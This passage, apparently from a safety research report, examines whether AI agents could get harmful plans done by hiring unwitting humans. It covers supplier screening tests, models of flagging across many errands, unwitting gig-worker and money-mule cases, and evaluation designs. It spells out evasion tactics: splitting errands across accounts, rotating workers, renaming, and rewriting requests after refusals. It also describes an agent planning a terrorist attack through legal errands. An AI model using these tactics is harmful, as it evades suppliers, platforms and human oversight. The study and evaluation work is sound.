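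One of the unpublished studies may be especially informative. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* sets out a plan to vary both the customers and the riskiness of the sequences. This could help separate suspicion of the buyer from suspicion of the order, which the MIT result can't do.

DNA makers had failed a simpler test in 2006, when journalists from The Guardian ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and received it, according to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. The controversy may have helped persuade governments and companies to develop screening. But after nearly two decades of voluntary effort, most companies still shipped the MIT orders. The 2026 essay also gives a first-hand account of ordering a short piece of Ebola virus DNA in 2025 and receiving it with no questions asked. That single order shows only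 that a gap in screening remained somewhere.

### Three tests of radioactive material

Sellers of radioactive material work under much stricter rules. Their customers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or, in some states, a state agency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, has tested this system undercover at least three times. It wanted to know whether someone could buy material for a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material.

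In 2007, GAO investigators obtained a genuine licence from the NRC for a company that existed only on paper, as GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes. They then approached two suppliers, and both offered to sell, according to Government Executive's *Undercover officials get license to buy dirty bomb materials* (2007). The investigators did not get a licence in Maryland, where state officials told them that inspectors would have to visit the company's premises, PBS News Hour (2007) reported. The NRC responded to the test by requiring face-to-face meetings with applicants.

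In a second test, published in 2016, GAO applied for three licences and got one. White (2016), writing for the NRC, confirms that the investigators then ordered from two companies. GAO secured commitments from sellers. The NRC promised to update its training and self-reviews. By then it had tightened its controls on the most dangerous materials, but ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the new controls generally didn't cover the category GAO had tried to buy.

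The NRC says the third test began in 2020 with five shell companies in four states. Two sellers shipped radioactive material, which GAO refused and returned, according to ASIS International's *Agency Uncovers Vulnerability in Radioactive Material Protections*. GAO then recommended that the NRC immediately require sellers to verify this category of licence. In August 2022, that requirement still covered only the two most dangerous of five categories, according to Defense News' *Shell companies purchase radioactive materials prompting push for nuclear licensing reform* (2022).

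| Test | Approached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing officials, 2007 | 2 agencies | 1 granted a licence |
| Sellers of radioactive material, 2007 | 2 | 2 offered to sell |
| Licensing officials, 2016 | 3 applications | 1 licence granted |
| Sellers of radioactive material, 2016 | 2 | 2 accepted orders |
| DNA makers, 2023 | 38 | 36 shipped |

The 2022 test isn't in the table because two completed sales don't give a rate without the number of sellers approached.

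In the first two tests, the officials stopped three of five attempts, while the sellers stopped none of four, even though they surely understood what the material could do. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that sellers trust credentials. A seller who sees a licence may reasonably assume that a regulator has already judged the buyer safe.

The Maryland case also shows that a check can work even if nobody is suspicious. Officials told the investigators about a routine visit, and that ended the attempt. An evaluation that counted only flags would miss this.

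### What the law requires of DNA makers

No general US law requires DNA companies to screen their orders. The Select Agent Regulations do control the possession, use and transfer of genetic material that can directly produce certain listed viruses, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains. Edison and colleagues complain that much of what DNA makers sell falls outside these regulations, so the companies have no legal duty to monitor or restrict it.

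The government has mostly relied on advice and on conditions attached to its money:

| What the rule covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possessing or transferring certain listed genetic material | Restricted by law |
| DNA bought with federal life-sciences funding | Screening is becoming a condition of the funding |
| DNA bought by everyone else | Screening is voluntary |

Guidance from the US health department (HHS, 2023) recommends standards for all DNA makers but isn't binding. A companion HHS guide advises them to verify that a customer is legitimate when an order contains a "sequence of concern", meaning one linked to a dangerous organism or toxin. The customer check therefore depends on the sequence check. If the screening software doesn't recognise a dangerous order, the company may never look closely at the buyer, so multiplying the two checks' failure rates would underestimate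 the chance that such an order gets through.

In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from companies that screen orders, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* sets out. The companies themselves declared that they did so. On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced this framework with a stricter policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, summarises the new policy.

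Under the new policy, approved suppliers must use screening software that a government standards agency has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The agency will run its own covert tests, which may eventually produce official detection rates. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding.

But the policy won't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't cover private buyers, so a company that sells only to them can still decide not to screen. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the screening requirement to the rest of the market, but neither had passed when NTI described them in November.

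DNA makers themselves want a law requiring screening, partly because those that screen have to compete with those that don't. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 letter in which several of them joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in asking Congress for such a law. The AI developers' support suggests that they don't think existing voluntary screening is good enough.

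Other governments are moving in the same direction. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) examines efforts in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand, and argues that access to the American market could push foreign companies to screen. This has apparently started to happen. The IFP essay cites a conversation with a German DNA maker that had adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants.

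### Why partial screening may not help much

If some companies don't screen, a requester who fails at one can try another. The IFP essay includes a mathematical model of this, and a simplified version shows how it works. Suppose a share *c* of companies screen, screening catches a harmful order with probability *e*, and the requester picks a company at random. One attempt succeeds with probability:

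s = 1 − ce

Now suppose that each caught attempt has a probability *r* of ending the whole campaign, because police intervene or the requester gives up. Otherwise the requester tries again. The chance of eventual success is:

P = s / (s + (1 − s)r)

If screening catches 90% of harmful orders and half of those catches end the campaign, the requester eventually succeeds 90% of the time when 20% of companies screen, 63% when 60% do, and 44% when 80% do. Each additional company that screens helps more than the last. The essay reaches a similar conclusion with its full model and sets a target of at least 80%.

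The result depends heavily on *r*. If nobody acts on a caught order, *r* is zero, and a requester who keeps trying will always succeed eventually unless every company catches every attempt. So a company that cancels a suspicious order without reporting it does about as much to stop the requester as a gig worker who closes the page. The requirement to report flagged orders may therefore matter as much as the requirement to screen them.

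### Orders that involved an AI

There seems to be no published covert test in which an AI agent placed a disguised order with a specialist supplier. The closest cases involve harmless projects with a human in charge.

In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), researchers had an AI system design short pieces of DNA to bind to particular human proteins. Integrated DNA Technologies, a large DNA maker, checked the customer and the sequences before making the DNA. The order was harmless, so it can't be used to estimate how often suppliers detect suspicious orders, but it shows that AI-designed orders are becoming part of a DNA maker's normal work.

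*Opus made a biodevice w me*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how its writer built a biological device with help from Anthropic's Claude. The writer was flagged by compliance staff while buying supplies but still finished the project. If the project was as harmless as it sounds, the flag was a false positive that the writer overcame. This is one person's account, but it suggests that a project can go ahead even after a specialist flags the buyer.

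### How far the results carry over

The covert tests show how many requests got through, because GAO and the MIT team sent the requests themselves. The platforms' removal figures don't show this, so the result of 36 out of 38 is more informative about detection than hundreds of thousands of removals.

Neither specialist suppliers nor gig workers offered much protection when a request looked ordinary. About half of the Mechanical Turk workers balked at copying a realistic credit card, but the problem with that request was obvious. The DNA orders were disguised, so they are more comparable to the task with the scrawled word, which hardly any workers balked at. These results therefore don't show that specialists are less observant than gig workers.

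Detection rates probably don't transfer between trades. DNA makers can screen every order with software, while a contract laboratory may need a scientist to work out what an experiment is for. The IFP essay says that contract laboratories, and *cloud laboratories* that clients operate remotely, need securing next. There appear to be no published covert tests of either, so a developer worried about an agent hiring one would have to guess the detection rate.

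The habit of trusting credentials seems more likely to carry over, because it comes from how organisations divide responsibility. A contract laboratory may assume that the client's safety committee has approved a project, much as a seller of radioactive material assumes that the regulator has approved the buyer.

All of these tests also relied on skilled people to pose as customers. An AI agent might write less convincing orders, or it might write better ones and send many more. An agent would find it harder to pass checks that require someone to be physically present, such as Maryland's site visit, because it would have to involve a person, who might also become suspicious.

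## Do workers stay unaware as the number of tasks grows?

In real cases where large numbers of people worked without knowing what the work was for, most seem to have stayed unaware for weeks or years. The truth usually came out through a journalist, a bank or a missing pay cheque, and only occasionally through the tasks themselves. This differs from a simple model in which each errand can independently raise an alarm and any single alarm ends the plan. In that model, long plans nearly always fail, because a harmful plan that needs forty errands gives people forty chances to notice something.

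### The chance that nobody flags anything

Suppose that someone flags each task with probability *p*, and that what happens to one task has no effect on the others. The chance that all *n* tasks pass is:

P(all pass) = (1 − p)^n

With *p* = 5% and *n* = 20, the requester would succeed 36% of the time, even though any single task would pass 95% of the time.

This probably overstates how well people would detect a long plan, because the tasks in a plan have a lot in common. The same agent writes them all. If it is good at making errands look ordinary, all twenty will look ordinary, and if it is clumsy, several may look odd. To allow for this, let *p* differ from one plan to the next but stay the same for every task within a plan. A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe a probability that varies like this. With parameters 0.5 and 9.5, its average is still 5%, but half of all plans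 have a *p* below about 2.4%, and a few have a much higher one. The chance that all *n* tasks pass is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all plans:

P(all pass) = (9.5/10) × (10.5/11) × … × ((8.5 + n)/(9 + n))

For 20 tasks this comes to 56%, about one and a half times the simple model's figure. For 40 tasks it is more than three times the simple model's figure, and the ratio keeps growing as tasks are added.

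| Number of tasks | All pass if *p* is 5% for every plan | All pass if *p* varies between plans and averages 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 69% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% |
| 40 | 13% | 43% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 29% |

Variation in the risk of being flagged helps the requester only if the risk varies between plans, rather than between tasks in the same plan. If half the tasks in a twenty-task plan carried no risk and the other half carried 10%, all twenty would pass 35% of the time, slightly less often than if every task carried 5%. The average flag rate for single tasks is therefore a poor guide to long plans, because it doesn't show whether the same requesters get through every time.

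Each task that goes unflagged is evidence that the plan is well disguised. In the Beta model, a plan that has completed 20 tasks without a flag has a 1.7% chance of being flagged on the next task.

The 5% and the Beta parameters are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often people flag harmful errands from an AI agent. A rough figure exists for harmful errands that look exactly like harmless ones. People will flag both equally often, so *p* is the false positive rate. The keyword rules that Mehta and Deshkumar wrote for RentAHuman had a false positive rate of 0.4% by their own count. At that rate, there is a 92% chance that none of twenty such errands would be flagged.

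*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper on agents that hire people to commit crimes, describes a plan in which an agent working towards a terrorist attack pays different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event will take place and buy tickets for it. Each errand is legal, and someone who knew about only one would have no reason to object.

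### One worker or many

A requester with twenty errands also has to decide how many people to hire. Someone who has already been paid for a job will probably be less wary than a new worker, but may start to see a pattern after enough errands.

In an invented example of how these effects trade off, a worker has a 5% chance of flagging the first errand, a 1% chance of flagging the second, and a chance that rises by one percentage point with each errand after that. One worker would complete all twenty errands without flagging any only 12% of the time. Twenty workers doing one errand each would do so 36% of the time, and five workers doing four each would do so 57% of the time. A requester might therefore do best to give each worker a few errands and then replace them.

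### Asking until someone agrees

When a worker refuses, the requester can ask someone else. Suppose that each person asked completes the task with probability *a*, and that someone who refuses reports the request with probability *r*. Silent refusals make no difference except to cost time, so only completions and reports matter. The next event that matters is a completion with probability a/(a + (1 − a)r), and the chance of *k* completions before any report is:

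P(k completions before a report) = (a/(a + (1 − a)r))^k

In the Mechanical Turk experiment with a realistic credit card, *a* was 32.8%, so a requester would have to ask about 30 people to get ten completions. If 5% of refusers report the request, the requester has a 38% chance of getting all ten before the first report.

Of these inputs, only *a* comes from a measurement, and some of the people counted as refusers had probably just lost interest. The answer depends heavily on *r*, but the 5% used here is a guess, because none of the refusal experiments counted reports to anyone who could have intervened.

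| What changes | Ten completions before a report stops the plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing (*a* = 32.8%, *r* = 5%) | 38% |
| Only 1% of refusers report | 82% |
| 20% of refusers report | 3% |
| Higher pay doubles *a* to 65.6% | 77% |
| The request looks harmless, so *a* is 75% | 85% |
| Only a third of reports lead to any action | 71% |

Doubling *a* is realistic, since higher pay had roughly that effect when Lasecki and colleagues repeated their experiment. The 75% is the share of workers who came back after typing the misleading word in the scrawled word task. The final row uses the share of user reports that Upwork acted on in 2025.

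The last row still overstates the defenders' chances, because it assumes that any action ends the whole plan. A moderator who closes one account stops only the errands that came from that account. To stop the rest, somebody has to realise that the errands are connected. If only one in four actions also stopped the other errands, the requester's chance of completing the plan would rise from 71% to 92%.

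A report also has to arrive in time. The model counts everyone who completes a task as silent, though in practice some will do the work and tell someone the next day. AML Analytics' *Following the fraud* (2025) summarises a study of *money mules*, people who move criminals' money through their own bank accounts. The study found that 28% of the money left the mules' accounts within 15 minutes. A mule who became suspicious that evening would be too late to recover that share.

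### Workers who never learned the purpose

All these models assume that a task contains something for a worker to notice, but often it doesn't. In the largest documented examples, companies sold gig workers' output to armed forces. People disagree about whether that work was harmful, but much like someone who unwittingly helps with a harmful task, the workers couldn't see what they were contributing to.

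Premise Data, a San Francisco company, pays people small sums to photograph places, count cash machines and answer surveys. PetaPixel's *Photo App Turns Users Into Unwitting Spies for US Military* (2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Premise had 600,000 contributors in 43 countries by 2019 and has earned at least $5 million from military projects since 2017. The app didn't tell contributors who the client was, and no public count exists of how many of them did military tasks.

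Law in Action's *How to Spy on Your Own Country for $1.25 per day*, an excerpt from the Journal's article, describes Premise's 2019 pitch to American special operations forces in Afghanistan. The company offered to have contributors map mosques, banks and internet cafés, and to covertly monitor phone and Wi-Fi signals across 100 square kilometres. Tasks would have to "safeguard true intent". Another company document suggested tasks such as counting bus stops, which would give contributors a reason to move around while the app gathered data in the background. A contributor could fully understand such a task without knowing its purpose, because the client would want the background data rather than the count.

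Gizmodo reports that Premise told the Journal the pitch was hypothetical and didn't reflect its work for military clients. Premise (2021) also objects to the word "unwitting", arguing that it tells contributors up front that it will sell their data and that market research firms rarely name the final customer. This is a fair description of normal practice, but a general warning doesn't help contributors tell whether a particular photograph is for a public health survey or an army.

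A few contributors became suspicious. One Afghan user saw several requests to photograph Shiite mosques in a part of Kabul that Islamic State had attacked repeatedly. He thought they might involve spying and didn't do them. The locations worried him because he knew the area, but someone who didn't might have missed the risk, since the work was otherwise the same as any other photography task.

When Premise contributors in Yemen ignored a request to assess damaged buildings for a United Nations agency, the company asked them why. They said the area was unsafe, and Premise withdrew the task. A harmful requester could also ask why workers ignored a task and use their answers to write a more convincing request.

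Suspicion can also be misplaced. In 2022 a leader in Ukraine's military claimed that Russia was using the Premise app to collect data about targets, and Premise suspended its work there while denying the claim, NBC Bay Area reported. Days later, Premise announced that a law enforcement body had investigated and cleared it, that Google had restored the app to its store, and that work would resume. If Premise's account is accurate, the most public alarm about the company was a false positive. An earlier project in Ukraine caused much less alarm, although the US Defense Department was funding it. Slashdot's *Gig App Gathering Data for US Military, Others Prompts Safety Concerns* describes how contributors photographed fields in 2019 to test whether satellite software could tell barley from wheat. Armed soldiers chased one contributor away from a field beside a checkpoint, and Premise says it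 deleted the task once it learned of the checkpoint.

Insiders and reporters revealed the company's military work. Premise sued a former employee, Alex Pompe, alleging that Pompe had told the Gates Foundation, a Premise client, about this work in March 2019. The Journal's article appeared two years later. Poulson reports that the chief executive eventually confirmed in a court declaration that Premise had military and intelligence clients.

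Workers on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video automatically, had even fewer clues. The Intercept (2019) reports that Google, a contractor on the project, sent images in October 2017 to a company later called Figure Eight. Figure Eight's gig workers marked the buildings, trees and other objects in them. A Figure Eight account executive confirmed that the workers didn't know they were working for Google or the military. Gizmodo gives their number only as "unspecified". Marking a building is the same job whether the image will train a driverless car or a military drone, so workers could have done it a thousand times without learning which it was for. In the simple model, *p* is close to zero and the number of tasks hardly matters.

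The executive also said in September 2018 that he knew of no discontent among the workers after Project Maven became public. That isn't strong evidence that they didn't mind, because many of them may not have known that the news concerned them. The Intercept's report on the workers' role came out in February 2019.

A similar pattern appears at Appen, an Australian company that recruits about a million people to prepare data for AI systems. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) reports that Appen held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. Ismail, a Somali living in a refugee camp in Kenya, transcribed Somali recordings for Appen. He and his friends often asked each other what the recordings were for and never worked it out. A clip might last two minutes, and the next one would be about something else. Reporters couldn't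 establish whether those recordings went to the military. Because the work was divided up, even a manager who ran teams of Somali transcribers didn't always know why a client wanted the data.

### Recruits who found out too late

Criminals also recruit large numbers of people who don't know what they are part of, and their tasks do contain clues. In a *reshipping scam*, criminals buy goods with stolen credit cards and have them delivered to someone who answered a work-at-home advertisement. The recruit repacks the goods and posts them abroad. *Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, 2015) analysed records from seven websites that ran such schemes. One site used 881 recruits to handle 5,996 packages in nine months, about seven each.

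Several details might have made a careful recruit suspicious. The parcels arrived in the name of the credit card's owner, not the recruit's. The onward shipping labels gave a false sender and declared a fraction of the goods' true value. In one case, the customs form described a new $399 games console as a used one worth $90. Hao and colleagues call the recruits both willing and unsuspecting, but don't measure how many knew about the fraud.

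Some recruits began to doubt the job when post office clerks asked where they had got their shipping labels. Criminals had been paying for the labels with stolen cards, which made the labels more likely to fail a check. To prevent such questions, the people running the sites banned these labels and threatened fines of up to $1,000 for supplying them.

Most recruits apparently found out when the money didn't come. One site promised $2,500 a month, then cut off contact after about 30 days, just before the first payment was due. In one set of messages, the recruit asked about the pay cheque on days 30, 35 and 36, and got no reply to the last question. Not paying recruits saved the organisers money. It also meant that they replaced workers after only a few packages each, which is roughly the best strategy under the invented numbers above.

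These figures allow a rough test of the simple model. If each of the 881 recruits had an equal and independent chance of making a report that would close the site, that chance would have to be below about one in 1,270 for the site to have even a 50% chance of surviving them all. Far more recruits than that must have realised that something was wrong when their salary failed to arrive. So either hardly any of them told the authorities, or their reports didn't close the site, which was still running when the researchers wrote. Some recruits may have stayed silent because they knew they had been cheated out of a salary but not that the goods were stolen. The test is also slightly biased against the model, because a site that closed early would have left fewer records to study.

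Research on money mules shows more clearly what people know while they are still involved. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK Home Office, divides mules into three groups: "complicit" mules know they are breaking the law, "witting" mules suspect it or ignore obvious signs, and "unwitting" mules don't realise it. People can move between these groups as they learn more.

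The researchers surveyed 208 people who had said they would be willing to move money in hypothetical situations, 99 of whom had actually done so. The survey wasn't representative, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all mules are unwitting. About 36% of the reported activities happened only once, and 80% came at the request of someone the person knew, online or offline. The researchers also started with 159 contacts to find mules to interview, and the nine who gave interviews were all unwitting.

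Participants often overlooked their suspicions, especially when they trusted the recruiter or the work looked like a legitimate job. Recruiters left them little time to think by contacting them frequently, and put more pressure on anyone who hesitated. Adi's ten messages to a WIRED reporter in one day suggest that an AI agent could easily do the same. Friends or relatives often helped people stop by confirming that something was wrong. In other cases, the work ended because a bank froze the account, the police intervened, or the recruiter stopped asking.

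Finding the workers doesn't necessarily lead to the organisers. An international police operation in 2023 identified 10,759 money mules but only 474 recruiters, according to the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. That is about 23 mules per recruiter, compared with 39 in the previous year's operation, based on figures in OCCRP's *Thousands Arrested in Global Crackdown on Money Mules* (2022). Neither count separates people who knew what they were doing from people who didn't.

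### Finding out together

Workers who discuss their tasks with each other may recognise a plan that none of them could see alone. The clearest case comes from *Done Data Work?* (Kauffman, 2026), which describes the author's work on Mechanical Turk for GeoHIVE, a requester that paid between 25 and 65 cents for marking objects in a set of satellite or aerial photographs. For several years, workers marked objects such as whales, tortoises and solar panels. Then GeoHIVE asked them to mark border crossings, and its examples showed footpaths and single tyre tracks in a desert.

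Kauffman completed a few of these, felt sure that someone would use the results to catch people, and stopped. Other workers had also started looking into the requester and found that GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar, a satellite company with contracts from the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Kauffman doesn't know which of the tasks, if any, contributed to those contracts.

Workers became suspicious of GeoHIVE's tasks only because the tasks changed. Years of harmless work had given workers no reason to investigate, and they might have been put off sooner if the requester had started with the footpaths. It also helped that the requester had kept the same name, because workers could look it up. An agent can change names far more easily, and one account on RentAHuman posted 20 tasks under three names.

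| Who did the work | How many took part | How many knew the purpose | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise contributors | 600,000 in total, unknown for military tasks | Not counted, though one user suspected spying | A former employee, by the company's account, and the press |
| Project Maven image labellers | Not published | None, according to Figure Eight | The press |
| Appen workers | About a million in total, unknown for military tasks | Appen told none of them | The press |
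| GeoHIVE workers | Not published | A few guessed | A change in the tasks, then workers' own research |
| Recruits at one reshipping site | 881 | Not measured | Unpaid wages, for most |
| Money mules | 10,759 identified in 2023 | Not measured | Friends, banks, police or a loss of trust |

These cases are public because something eventually revealed them, so the list leaves out any scheme whose workers are still unaware. It also leaves out plans that failed after a few tasks because someone complained.

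Turkopticon gives Mechanical Turk workers a place to share what they find, but its ratings don't cover whether a job harms someone else. Comparing notes also fails when nobody has any useful information to share, as Ismail and his friends discovered.

Having more tasks helps the defenders, at least up to a point. Suppose each worker has a 20% chance of mentioning their errand on a shared forum. With Krook's five errands, the chance that two or more appear there is only 26%. With forty errands, it is more than 99%. However, someone still has to notice, among thousands of other posts, that one about a backpack and one about a storage unit belong together. If the errands come from different accounts and nobody has a reason to be worried, probably nobody will connect the posts.

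Naming the client makes that step much easier. The platform Toloka happened to show who had commissioned each task, so the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) could report that workers there were helping two Russian companies develop facial recognition. Both companies supply Moscow's city surveillance system. The work, which included drawing boxes around human bodies, was creepy but not obviously wrong.

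Project Maven shows what workers can do when they know a project's purpose and can talk to each other. Google employees learned about the project and protested, and several resigned. Google then announced that it wouldn't renew the contract. The gig workers who helped build the same system were scattered across countries, worked on separate small tasks and didn't know who the client was. Google's employees also had more bargaining power, so knowledge alone might not have been enough for the gig workers to stop the project.

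### Suspecting and not asking

The mules who overlooked their suspicions also raise a legal question. Krook, who writes mainly about English law, explains that a person who carries out part of a crime without knowing it is an *innocent agent*, and whoever used them is legally responsible. In an old case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife.

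English courts have held that someone who helps with a crime is guilty only if they know at least the "essential matters" that make up the offence. The person who buys a backpack for Krook's imaginary terrorist knows none of them, and so commits no crime.

*Wilful blindness*, which Krook calls wilful ignorance, lies between these two. A worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may be guilty, because the law can treat refusing to find out as a guilty state of mind. The "witting" mules in the Home Office study roughly fit this description. To be an innocent agent, then, a worker must actually be unaware of the crime, not just avoid confirming it.

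In the models above, a worker who suspects the truth but finishes the job counts as a completion, just like one who suspects nothing. A harmful plan can therefore succeed even if some workers guess the truth, as long as they stay quiet, and money or embarrassment may be enough to keep them from speaking up.

Krook considers the liability of the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker in five situations where an agent organises a crime. In only one of the 20 outcomes is a party clearly liable, and that is the user who deliberately orders the crime. In ten, liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine the party is not liable. The worker's liability depends on what they knew in all five situations. If the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only human the police can identify, which gives the police a reason to look hard for evidence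 that the worker knew.

To close these gaps, Krook suggests stricter liability for workers where the risk is common knowledge. Courts might also come to expect workers to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. For example, a worker would have to make some checks before accepting a huge money transfer at an agent's request. This could lead some witting workers to ask questions or refuse, but it would do little about a well-prepared requester. *Inside the minds of money mules*, the law firm TLT's summary of the Home Office study, reports that some money mules tried to check their employer and found nothing wrong because the recruiters had copied real companies' websites and ran a full hiring process.

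Heavier liability could also discourage workers from reporting. Jeffreson and colleagues found that people who were already involved feared coming forward, partly because they didn't know whether the authorities would treat them as victims or as criminals. The study's participants suggested anonymous helplines to address this fear. A worker who realises after the fourth errand that something is wrong has useful information about the first three, but can't report it without admitting to having done them. When a plan is split into many errands, protecting workers who come forward late may do more good than punishing those who failed to ask questions, because a late reporter may be the only person outside the plan who has seen more than one part of it.

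## How can an evaluation measure suspicion and screening?

The calculations for long plans use a guessed flag rate. No published test seems to have had an AI agent send suspicious job requests to workers while researchers counted the flags. Zhu and Cai argue that evaluators should treat human involvement as a safeguard that can fail in its own ways, which means testing it. A test with consenting participants and a cooperating platform could measure how often they catch requests that look suspicious, though no ethical test can show how people would respond to a truly dangerous request.

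Evaluators have four main designs to choose from:

| Design | What it measures | Main bias | Cost | Ethical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or a language model plays the worker | Whether the agent can brief a worker and check the result | Staff know it is a test, and models cooperate too readily | Low | Few |
| Paid participants agree to receive requests of undisclosed origin | Questions, refusals and reports | Participants may expect a trick | Moderate | Deception needs ethical review and a debriefing |
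| The agent posts harmless proxy tasks on a live platform | Screening and workers' normal behaviour | The tasks may be too innocent to worry anyone | Moderate to high | Workers haven't consented |
| Evaluators apply field data to a model's written requests | Screening of text | Records leave out whatever nobody noticed | Low, once the data exist | Privacy of people in the records |

### Staff and simulated workers

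When Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and also played the wholesaler. The model had no obvious way of knowing that the wholesaler was Andon Labs. It could email Andon Labs to ask for physical help or order stock, but the email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment. This design can show how well an agent briefs people, but it can't measure suspicion because the staff already know who is asking and why.

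A language model can play the worker even more cheaply, but it is a poor substitute for a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing the same customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point scale of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with real people.

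The choice of model to play the customer also affects the results. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing this model moved an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulations matched real speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well.

Both teams studied customers, not hired workers. But Köbis and colleagues found that models follow dishonest instructions more readily than people do, which suggests that simulated workers have the same problem and will probably refuse too rarely.

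### Participants who agree to some secrecy

Research on phishing, in which fraudulent messages trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password, offers a model for testing real people. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails". They didn't mention phishing or say that they would track clicks, because either disclosure would have made participants suspicious.

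Each participant received one of four kinds of email. The click rate was 12% for ordinary scam emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by an AI system, and 56% for AI emails that a person had helped with. An evaluator could test job requests the same way, counting acceptances instead of clicks. The $5 rewards would have totaled about $505, so staff time was probably the larger cost.

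This study also shows how results can leave out the effect of screening. Email services blocked the researchers' first choices for the ordinary scam email, so the researchers toned it down until every service they tried let it through. The 12% figure therefore applies to an email already adjusted to pass. An evaluation of job requests should also count the blocked drafts.

The WhatsApp study, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, shows what an ethics board may require. The board let the researchers hide the AI on four conditions: the risk was no greater than in everyday messaging, disclosure would ruin the experiment, no honest method would work, and volunteers would learn the truth immediately afterwards and could delete their data. The researchers also screened volunteers for distress and reviewed the chats twice a day. A request to phone a library could probably meet these conditions, but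 one that left people believing they had helped a burglar might not.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such experiments, run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants chatted with a model that had a hidden goal of steering them towards a particular choice, while a control group read information cards. Everyone then had a debriefing that ended with a compulsory quiz.

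Results differed between countries, so a refusal rate from one country may not hold in another. The number of manipulative tactics the model used didn't reliably predict whether people changed their minds. If the same is true of job requests, counting the suspicious phrases in an agent's messages won't show how workers would react.

### Live platforms

Workers behave normally in a test on a live platform because they don't know they are being tested. Only a live test can cover the platform's full defences, including account checks and moderators who notice patterns over several days.

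But those workers never agreed to take part. If the platform punishes people for accepting a suspicious job, a worker could lose an account they depend on. The test would also take moderators' time and might break the platform's rules. The covert tests of DNA makers and sellers of radioactive material had official backing, which a private evaluator will usually lack.

A platform could avoid some of these problems by running the test itself. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* describes a government ministry that sent its own staff an imitation phishing email asking them to link their accounts to their mobile numbers. Clues such as a misspelt sender address and an altered logo made it about as hard to spot as real phishing emails of the time. A labour marketplace could tell workers that it sometimes posts test jobs, then pay everyone who accepts or reports one. The announcement might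 make workers warier, but if the platform kept running such tests, that wariness would be part of its defences.

### Field data

An evaluator can also ask a model to write hundreds of postings and run them through a platform's screening rules, or compare them with past postings whose outcomes are known. This involves no workers, so it is fast and safe.

The WhatsApp researchers ran a similar test on scam conversations, generating 250 of each of several kinds and passing them through three commercial filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of tax scams but only 2.0% of romance scams, in which the scammer spends days being friendly before asking for money. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance scams, but always because of a harmless message, such as a joke about someone's awkwardness. Evaluators should therefore record why a filter flagged a request, because a flag for the wrong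 reason won't help a reviewer find the harm.

Past records contain only the abuse that somebody recognised, which is the biggest weakness of field data. A model's postings may also do worse or better on a live site, where the agent could rewrite anything the platform blocked.

### The proxy-task problem

A test on real workers has to use a harmless task, which may not arouse the suspicion that the harmful one would. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent could hire someone to collect a dangerous chemical, and has it hire someone to collect a bag of salt instead. Nearly every worker would accept, but the evaluator would learn almost nothing about whether they would collect the chemical.

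Bolder experiments can't solve this because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't justify causing participants real harm. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a common compromise. Its researchers decided against sending AI-written phishing emails to their intended targets and instead asked other people to rate how suspicious the emails seemed. But someone who rates a request as suspicious might still accept it for money.

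A good proxy keeps every clue that the worker would meet in the harmful task and removes only the harm. A call about a library's opening hours sounds the same whatever its purpose, so the harmless version is a perfect proxy. Salt is a weaker proxy for a hazardous chemical because it lacks the warning label and the questions the seller might ask. The evaluator might instead use a sealed container of water with a hazard label.

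An evaluator can also add clues that make a task unrealistically suspicious. If the evaluator writes "tell nobody about this" into the posting, many workers will balk, but a competent agent would have left that out. It is better to set only the facts that the agent couldn't hide, and let the agent decide what else to tell the worker.

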